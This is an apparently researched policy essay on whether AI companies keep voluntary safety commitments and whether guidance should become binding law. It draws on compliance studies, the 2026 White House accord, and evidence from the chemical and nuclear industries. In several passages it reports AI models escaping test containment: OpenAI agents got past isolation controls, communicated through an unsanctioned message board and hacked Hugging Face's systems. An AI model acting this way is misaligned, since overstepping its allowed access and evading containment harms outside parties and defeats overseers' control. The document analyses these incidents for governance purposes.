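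| Subject | Guidance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the EU | Consultation June 2025, draft May 2026; apparently no final text after 18 months | Omnibus proposed November 2025, in force July 2026: 8 months |
| General-purpose models in the EU | GPAI Code begun July 2024, finished July 2025: 12 months | AI Act proposed April 2021, published July 2024: 39 months |
| AI incidents in the US | NIST workshop May 2026, ten practices October 2026: 5 months | California's SB 53 introduced January 2025, signed September 2025: 9 months |
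| Planned updates to medical AI in the US | FDA draft April 2023, final December 2024: 20 months; new edition 8 months later | FDA proposal April 2019, statute December 2022: 44 months |

Guidance was faster on three of the four, but these comparisons overstate its advantage. The AI Act covers far more than the Code, and the Code's drafters could start from duties that legislators had already settled. The FDA likewise wrote its guidance after Congress had approved the idea. On the other hand, SB 53 took longer than nine months if one includes the similar bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

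The exception in the first row is partly what one would expect, because moving a date is easier than classifying thousands of products. But the legislators also knew that if they had not acted by 2 August, companies across Europe would have had duties that nobody had fully explained. The Commission faced no penalty when it missed its own deadline on 2 February. A statutory deadline for guidance would be more effective if the duties could not begin until some months after publication. The Commission originally proposed something like this for the high-risk rules, with fixed dates as a backstop. But officials could then postpone a law by writing slowly, and the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

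Consultation takes up much of the time needed to produce guidance. An agency that skips consultation can act within weeks, as the US Department of Justice can with its memo on AI. But the department has reversed its policy on the use of guidance several times since 2018, and a company would struggle to build a compliance programme around a text that changes with each attorney general. Guidance that officials can revise quickly is most useful for details such as test methods, which a company can change without reorganising itself.

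Legislators can also include some guidance in the law itself. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices predate the ban on systems that generate intimate images, and its page on the Act still recommends them. But in the recitals of the Omnibus, legislators listed safeguards that developers could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They published this list in July 2026, more than four months before the ban took effect. The Commission gave less notice with each of its guidelines on the earlier prohibitions, general-purpose models and transparency.

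## Whether companies follow voluntary guidance

Few companies admit to ignoring official advice, so researchers have instead mostly studied whether companies keep the public promises they sign with governments, which have a fixed text and a list of signatories. The leading developers can document about three-quarters of what they promised the White House in 2023, and the other signatories less than half. For many of the gaps, nobody outside the company knows whether it broke the promise or just never described what it did.

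### Turning a promise into something to check

A researcher can't directly score a company's promise to protect its model weights, because every company will say it does so. The researcher has to split the promise into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company runs a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights. The researcher then decides what evidence counts, searches for it, and has a second person score the same questions separately. If the two scorers often disagree, the questions are too vague, and the original promise was probably too vague as well.

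A "no" can mean several things, and a "yes" can mean less than it seems to.

| Finding | What the researcher has seen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence that the company did it | A security policy that describes the insider programme |
| Broken | Evidence that the company did not do it | An incident report showing that no such programme existed |
| Undisclosed | Nothing either way | A security page that never mentions insiders |
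| Not applicable | The company has nothing that the promise covers | A promise to label AI-made images, from a company whose models only write text |

Scores based on public documents usually count broken and undisclosed promises alike as failures. Some also count promises that don't apply as successes.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point for an item if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the item.

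Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Chance alone would produce a fairly high rate, because two people answering "yes" at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the combinations. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to have "advanced privacy".

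The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

| What the companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Label AI-made audio and images, and help people identify them | 92% on average |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% on average |
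| Protect model weights | 17% on average |
| Share safety information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 companies |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company |

The abstract gives 17% for protecting model weights, but the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the paper's other numbers. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three items, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

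A company that scored zero on this promise may still have secured its model weights against theft. It may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, and Wang and colleagues point out that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. But for each of the three items, public documents showed that at least one company had met it, so the others could presumably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

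The scores are also too high in some respects. Eight companies that don't make audio or image models received full marks for labelling audio and images. Leaving those items out for these companies lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

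The study can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. Every signatory reports its models' capabilities, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten, but they already had the largest safety teams and the most practice at publishing documents.

The promises were also narrower than the publicity suggested. The White House's original text, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits the commitments that mention particular models to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which consisted of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. A company that never overtook its competitors could argue that these commitments did not apply to it. Officials partly fixed this for the companies that signed in September 2023, whose commitments cover any model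 more powerful than their own previous best.

The study's evidence is now almost two years old. Nobody formally undid the companies' commitments after Biden left office. California and the EU have begun to require developers of the largest models to document several of the same things, including how they protect weights. A repeat of the study would probably find fewer gaps among those developers, though the new laws would explain much of the difference. It might find less improvement at companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, which are not the laws' main targets.

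### Safety frameworks since the Seoul summit

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. This promise is much easier to check because the companies promised publication itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, or 60% of the twenty signatories. The companies had set themselves a deadline of February 2025. Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung were among the signatories missing from the list.

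METR also found that all twelve frameworks describe protections for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. These thresholds were central to what the companies promised in Seoul. If only frameworks that set them count, nine of the twenty signatories, or 45%, had kept their promise. Eight frameworks include conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities.

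These figures describe what companies have written, not what they do. METR has some stake in the subject, because it proposed this kind of framework in 2023. But METR quotes the published texts at length, and anyone can check its table against them.

A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to judge whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments. Google released an experimental version of the model to the public in March and published its first safety document for it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The dispute depended partly on whether an "experimental" release counted as a release, which the commitments did not specify. Google may well have tested the model properly before March, but the public had no way to know.

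In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revised version in August.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic revised its framework and dropped an earlier promise to hold back development unilaterally if its protections were not ready. Both companies published their reasons. A researcher who scores companies only against their current frameworks would miss both changes, so compliance studies need to keep the old versions.

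Since METR's count, the laws in California and the EU have become enforceable against the biggest developers, so publication by those companies is now weak evidence that voluntary promises work. Companies that signed in Seoul but fall outside these laws are now the better test.

### Grading companies on their safety

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives developers letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers) received grades in the D range. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities.

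These grades differ from Wang and colleagues' scores because the experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough, whatever it had promised. A company could keep every promise and still get a D if it had promised little. The index is therefore a useful check on studies of promises, where companies can score well by promising little. But the index is also more subjective, and the institute that chose the indicators has strong views about what companies should do.

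The December 2025 grades came before the incidents in which OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models reached outside systems during testing. The two companies with the best grades both had such incidents, so a good grade for published plans did not guarantee that a company's test environments would contain its models. The incidents don't show that the grades were wrong, since a company that monitors its models closely will discover more escapes.

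### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is the most important new promise to check. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, refer to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is almost certainly the same document, because Duball describes the same meeting, six signatories and four points.

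Mascellino describes the four commitments. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should assess them too. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The White House announced no penalty for a company that does none of this.

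The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last two columns below show how an outsider might check each deadline and what would remain unknown.

| Deadline | Promise | Evidence that would show it | What could still be wrong |
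|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its head, its size and whom it reports to | Executives may ignore its warnings |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the scope of the contract | The auditor may see very little |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself | The company may fall behind it |
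| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The text of the standards | The minimum may be very low |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | The date and the members' names | The members may depend on the chief executive |

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these dates binding but writes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The pledges are still voluntary, as Stan notes, so "binding" seems to mean only that the companies have agreed to the dates.

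By February a researcher could score six companies on five yes-or-no items. Most of the thirty answers will probably be "yes", for reasons that have little to do with safety. A company that promises only to "aim to" hold a meeting has kept its word even if the meeting never happens. The companies also have a month between hiring an auditor and setting their minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have no standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone examining a model.

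It will also be hard to tell what the accord changed, because the six companies had already adopted several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI, for instance, had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, but the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems got around it. OpenAI would still have earned a point on an item for having controls.

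The promise of an internal team has a similar weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company evidently had people who could see the problem. A better item would be how many times the team recommended a delay and what the executives did each time.

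Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after making a promise, which for the accord would be 29 March 2027. Such a report would be most useful if it separated practices the company adopted after September from those it already had, named the auditor, and described what the auditor had access to and mainly found. A developer could also write the accord's promises into its California framework, and SB 53 would then oblige it to keep them.

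### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed a second set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had brought the parties together two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse writes that they call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control, and that they include protection of the environment, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether they bind the signatories in any way.

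These principles are much harder to check than the accord. A researcher could turn "transparent" into an item about publishing test results, or environmental protection into one about reporting electricity use, but a company could fairly reply that it had never promised to do that. Nobody could write a yes-or-no item for human dignity that all the signatories would accept. The principles may still influence companies, since staff can quote them in an argument with management. But a researcher who wanted to score compliance in 2027 would first need the signatories to say what each principle commits them to do.

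### The unpublished US testing framework

Outsiders can at least read the accord, but not the framework under which the US government tests frontier models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and for setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

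On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

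The framework apparently remains secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and by mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

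The public therefore can't confirm or refute a developer's claim that it followed the framework. A company may announce that it submitted a model, and anyone can see when the model was released, but outsiders can't tell whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the tests were good, or whether officials treated companies alike. The framework may work well, but the government would have to publish more for outsiders to know.

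Secrecy also causes problems for developers. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. It proposes that officials give written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and allow an appeal to another authority. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) says the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, so their bigger competitors know more about what officials expect.

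The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them and an attacker might learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the timetable, the companies' obligations or the procedure for disputes. Officials could publish those, along with a monthly count of the models they tested, so that outsiders could check whether companies take part.

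Whether the framework is voluntary is also debatable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that in June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. A developer aware of this may cooperate whatever the framework says, and its cooperation would then be poor evidence that companies follow voluntary guidance.

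### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have relied on voluntary programmes for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the results. The best-known case began after a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American chemical companies feared for their industry's reputation, so their trade association created Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the association had no explicit penalty for those that did little.

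In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database of the toxic chemical releases that US plants must report. Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same lines of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

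Using more data, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found a larger effect. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that plants owned by members raised their air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. That is a large increase in an industry whose pollution was falling by about 4% a year.

In a companion study of chemical plants, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion immediately costs the company money and embarrasses the whole industry, while routine pollution is often legal and mostly harms other people. If so, self-regulation works best when the company would suffer from the failure.

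In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. These plants were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful alongside ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

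Britain's campaign to reduce salt in food is a more encouraging example. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency set voluntary targets for about 80 kinds of food and monitored companies' progress. Average salt consumption in England fell 15%, from 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 grams in 2011. Researchers measured salt in urine samples from the public, so officials did not have to rely on companies' own reports.

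In 2011 the government switched to a looser system based on companies' own pledges. Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019) found that the yearly fall in men's salt consumption then slowed from 0.20 grams to 0.11. Companies may have made the easy reductions first, but the timing fits Short and Toffel's results.

The nuclear industry shows that checks can work without being public. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and gives it a confidential rating. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the sociologist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute shared the ratings with all the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad rating was humiliating. The ratings also affected insurance premiums, and a federal regulator could shut a plant down. Safety improved greatly, but nobody can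 say how much of the improvement was due to the institute, because the regulator also became stricter after the accident.

### How far this transfers to AI

King and Lenox could do their study only because a law made every plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. AI companies face no equivalent requirement, so Wang and colleagues had to score companies' documents, which probably affected their result. They found that members of the AI industry body did much better than other companies. King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, did no better than non-members, and possibly worse. But scoring chemical companies by their published policies would surely have put Responsible Care members on top, since membership required adopting those policies.

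Statistical methods will also be less useful for AI. The chemical studies compared thousands of plants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of them sign the same pledges, so there are few non-signers to compare them with. Researchers will have to rely on individual cases and on comparing a company's conduct before and after a promise.

The finding about accidents is the most hopeful for AI. When a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, the developer faces lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from the EU, as OpenAI did. Developers therefore have strong reasons to keep promises about containment. They have weaker reasons to keep promises about harms that fall on strangers and are hard to trace, such as when a model makes fraud slightly easier for thousands of criminals. Some AI developers also warn of catastrophes larger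 than any a traditional chemical plant could cause, and a company's wish to avoid embarrassment may be too weak a safeguard against those.

Short and Toffel's results are less reassuring for the White House accord, because no US federal inspector routinely checks the signatories' safety controls, the government had shown in June that it was willing to force models off the market, and some signatories had recent incidents. The EU AI Office's scrutiny may make companies keep voluntary promises that overlap with their European duties. One test is whether the six signatories do better on the accord's controls, which resemble measures in the GPAI Code, than on its promise of an outside auditor for the whole system, which goes further than the Code.

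The nuclear institute is the closest model for the accord's auditors, because it too dealt with a few companies that shared a reputation. The chief executives of the six AI companies could agree to show each other their audit reports, which would cost little and expose a lazy company to its competitors. But the nuclear operators ran separate local businesses and had few secrets from each other, while AI developers compete for the same customers and would object to sharing details of their models. A technical institute might therefore have to read the full reports and give the companies only each other's ratings.

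## Arguments for voluntary and for binding guidance

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Less than three weeks earlier, a committee of MPs had listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and asked the government to close them, partly through legislation.

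Strictly speaking, guidance can't be binding, so people who ask for binding guidance want legislators to turn some recommendations into duties, or to give officials powers over matters that now depend on a company's consent. The two sides disagree about what should happen when a developer doesn't want to test its models or report accidents, but hardly anyone on either side objects to the practices themselves.

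### The case for voluntary guidance

Legislators ought to be confident that a safety test measures danger before they write it into law, and nobody can be confident of that for frontier models. A poor test does more harm in a statute than in a guidance document because every developer has to pass it, even those whose engineers know a better one, and developers gradually learn to build models that pass. British officials admitted in 2023 that the science of evaluation was too young to catch every risk, and NIST still calls its testing practices preliminary. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier (2026) argues more generally in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* that new governance should be limited to clear market failures that affect AI adoption and research, and to cases where uncertainty about the rules is holding back important work.

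This is a good argument against putting particular tests into law, but not against every duty. California's SB 53 and the EU's GPAI Code both require developers to explain their testing without prescribing the tests. Immature methods are also a problem for the voluntary approach, because a company's own finding that its model is safe is weak evidence if nobody can measure the danger well.

Reynolds argued mainly that compulsory testing could reduce Britain's access to new models. AISI sees models early because developers agree to show them. If Britain made testing compulsory, developers could release their models elsewhere first, and British officials would not receive them despite having a legal right to inspect them. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that officials fear a new regulator could cost AISI its early access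 to American models. That would be a serious loss because AISI's tests can reveal dangerous abilities that a government would want to know about as early as possible. AISI recently found, for example, that two OpenAI models could beat its hardest hacking test.

However, Britain has already lost access once without passing any law, when the White House asked developers to hold back their models in September. There is also some evidence on how much regulation delays public releases, a separate but related matter from AISI's early access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no statute on frontier models, so such a statute can't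 explain the 7%. If the other causes were the same in both places, all the differences between EU and British law together would account for the remaining 4 percentage points, or one release in 25. That would be a drawback, but a much smaller one than losing the frontier models altogether.

A related argument is that people are franker with someone who can't punish them. An engineer with a half-formed worry about a model may well mention it to AISI but not to a regulator. This argument is less convincing for accidents, because a company that has just had one already expects lawsuits and its lawyers are telling it to keep quiet. Legislators can encourage frankness by waiving penalties for prompt reports, as American aviation does.

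Small firms have good reason to object to binding rules, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A compliance programme costing $2 million a year would use 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $2 billion, but 20% at one with sales of $10 million. Different rules in different states raise the cost further. Londono (2026), also writing for Cato, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*.

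Legislators can deal with most of this by exempting small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold of $500 million. Voluntary guidance also costs small firms money. A start-up that sells to a bank may have to follow every guidance document the bank's lawyers know of, and it can't afford advice on which ones it could safely ignore, so a short binding list might suit it better.

Finally, officials can withdraw a mistaken recommendation more easily than legislators can repeal a mistaken law. The consultants and auditors who earn their living from a legal duty will also defend it. Legislators can move quickly when a deadline worries them, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules shows, but giving a new duty an expiry date is more reliable. The argument also considers only mistakes made by regulating, and a developer that releases a dangerous model's weights to the public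 makes a mistake that nobody can undo.

### Competition and the careful firm

The most important argument for binding duties is that a careful firm loses business to a careless one. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* makes this argument about AI developers. It contends that safety decisions become "reactive and strategic" under self-regulation, so competing laboratories should not be free to abandon vital safeguards.

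In a simple example, two developers, A and B, are about to release rival models, and official guidance recommends several weeks of extra testing. Each can comply or skip the tests. The table gives each developer's profit, using invented numbers.

| | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A skips** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B complies, A earns 12 by skipping and 10 by complying. If B skips, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by complying. A earns 2 more by skipping in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had complied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless, and both would welcome a rule that held the other to the tests.

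Suppose that an authority fines firms that skip. If it catches a skipper with probability p and imposes a fine F, the expected penalty is p × F, and firms do better by complying once that exceeds 2. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must be above 20, which is more than the 12 that a firm can earn by being the only one to skip. With a 50% chance, any fine above 4 is enough. A government that doubles the chance of detection can therefore halve the fine.

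The EU caps fines for general-purpose models at €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the company has a 10% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is €60 million. If a new model earns €1 billion in profit a year, launching it a month early brings in about €83 million, so skipping a month of tests would still be profitable. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent, because a 10% chance of losing a year's profit has an expected cost of €100 million.

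### What the example depends on

The result depends on the gain of 2, which is an invented number. If thorough testing prevents embarrassing failures after launch, the gain from skipping it shrinks and may vanish. If the first firm to launch takes most of the market, the gain could be far larger.

The example also assumes that the firms compete only once. Suppose instead that they compete over many releases, that each firm values every release at a fraction d of the one before, and that if either skips, both skip from then on. Complying every time is worth 10/(1 − d), while skipping now is worth 12 + 8d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when d is at least one half, so patient firms could keep a voluntary promise without a regulator.

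But firms have to be able to tell when a rival doesn't comply. If rivals notice with probability q, a firm does better by complying only when q is at least (1 − d)/d. For d = 0.9 that is one time in nine, which seems achievable if firms publish their test results or share an auditor. For d = 0.5 rivals would have to notice every time. A firm that thinks the next model will decide the race has a low d, and many developers may believe this now that they use AI to build their next models. Voluntary promises are therefore less likely to hold when firms believe the stakes are high.

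Another assumption is that the authority never fines a compliant firm. If it wrongly fines compliant firms 5% of the time and catches firms that skip the work 10% of the time, skipping raises the risk of a fine by only 5 percentage points, and the fine must exceed 40 instead of 20. A regulator with unreliable tests therefore needs harsher penalties to get the same effect, and some of them fall on compliant firms. This makes the argument about immature methods stronger than its supporters usually claim.

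Liability can provide some of the deterrence that would otherwise have to come from fines. Suppose that skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and that the accident would cause damage of 300. If courts always made the firm pay in full, skipping would cost it 3 on average and no fine would be necessary. But a firm with assets of 100 can lose only 100, so its expected cost is 1, and a fine has to supply the rest of the deterrent. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be above 10. For catastrophes, where the damage may be hundreds of times what the firm owns, liability deters much less than the harm would justify.

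Reputation can give firms a reason to comply. If customers avoid a firm that skipped while its rival complied, and this costs the firm 3, then a firm whose rival complies earns 9 by skipping and 10 by complying. Both firms will comply as long as each expects the other to. But if both skip, neither looks worse than the other, and a firm that complies alone still earns only 6. Both outcomes are stable, and a public pledge may be enough to move the firms from skipping to complying. This is probably the best theoretical case for voluntary agreements. However, it requires customers to know who skipped, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A firm could then exclude the awkward parts from its auditor's contract, and customers would be unable to tell it from a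 careful rival.

Some evidence suggests that developers see themselves in this position. OpenAI, for example, has a clause on relaxing its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that leading laboratories, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace of development and thought intervention was needed, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Companies also have less noble reasons to ask for rules, such as keeping out new competitors, so their requests are weak evidence of what the rules should contain.

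### Goodwill and public harm

The other arguments for binding duties don't depend on competition. One is that officials who rely on a company's goodwill lose it when they most need it. A company happily shares a model that performs well in tests, but it has reasons to share less after an accident or when it disagrees with officials about a release. In a 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, recounted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and had then hacked Hugging Face. She asked the government what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

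As another example, Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but the public can't judge them if the company alone decides what to remove.

Defenders of voluntary arrangements reply that a statute can compel a company to hand over a model but can't compel it to be helpful. Testers need to know which settings bring out a model's abilities and what went wrong in earlier versions, and a resentful company can give truthful answers that don't help them. This is a good reason to keep voluntary cooperation alongside a legal power, but not a reason to go without the power, because even in a friendly negotiation the company knows whether the law can compel access if the talks fail.

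Another argument for binding guidance is that a developer and its investors receive the profits from a release, while much of the damage falls on people who never agreed to the risk. A hospital whose systems go down because of somebody else's AI agent, for example, had no chance to choose a more careful developer. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) makes this argument for three American state laws. It warns that digital infrastructure and essential services are at risk if researchers can't stop their models from going rogue, and it calls the recent incidents "a warning shot".

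Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that the hospital can already sue, and that new rules should wait for harms that existing law handles badly. That argument is reasonable for small, traceable harms, but it fails when nobody can identify the model responsible or when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay. Harm to outsiders is also a textbook example of a market failure, so even Frazier's test might allow a narrow rule, although his wording mostly concerns failures that affect AI adoption and research.

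### The Commons committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest recent official argument for binding powers. The committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October and immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It then heard from AISI and senior officials, and agreed its report four weeks later. Given how quickly the committee worked, the report is better read as a list of missing powers than as a measurement of how often their absence has caused harm.

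The table sets each gap beside the nearest rule in the EU or California.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Developers set their own thresholds under the GPAI Code and SB 53 |
| 2. Statutory access to models | The European Commission can demand access in order to evaluate a model |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | The GPAI Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
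| 4. Controls on internal use, training and containment | California requires summaries of the risks from internal use |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | Signatories of the GPAI Code report to the AI Office before release |
| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | Both require it, with deadlines measured in days |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
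| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | No specific safeguard, though the EU's systemic-risk duties cover open models |
| 9. Liability and redress | New EU liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks |

Developers already deal with equivalents of most of these gaps, which weakens Reynolds' claim that no single country could pass such a law. California is only a state, but many of the developers have their headquarters there, and the EU has a market of about 450 million people. Britain has neither advantage, so it would do best to ask for documents that developers already prepare for the EU.

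The first gap is the hardest to close. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, while the EU and California have left the decision to developers. British regulators already set limits on the risk from industrial hazards, and generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable. But engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from data on thousands of valves, and nobody has comparable data on a new model. If Parliament set a numerical limit for AI now, no one could show whether a developer had met it.

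The MPs propose five approaches that would work together, rather than relying on one statute: targeted laws for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. Their economic argument is that people won't adopt AI unless they trust it, and that adoption could add up to £38 billion a year to output. This is the weaker part of the report, because people adopt plenty of technology that they say they distrust. The committee's case for powers over dangerous models doesn't depend on the £38 billion estimate.

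### Ministers' answers so far

The government normally answers a select committee within two months, so its reply would be due by January 2027. Ministers have so far given several answers that are not entirely consistent.

In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government tabled a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The powers would apply through critical suppliers, so a developer could be covered because an energy company uses its model. Smith opposes the clause and fairly complains that Parliament had little more than a day to scrutinise it.

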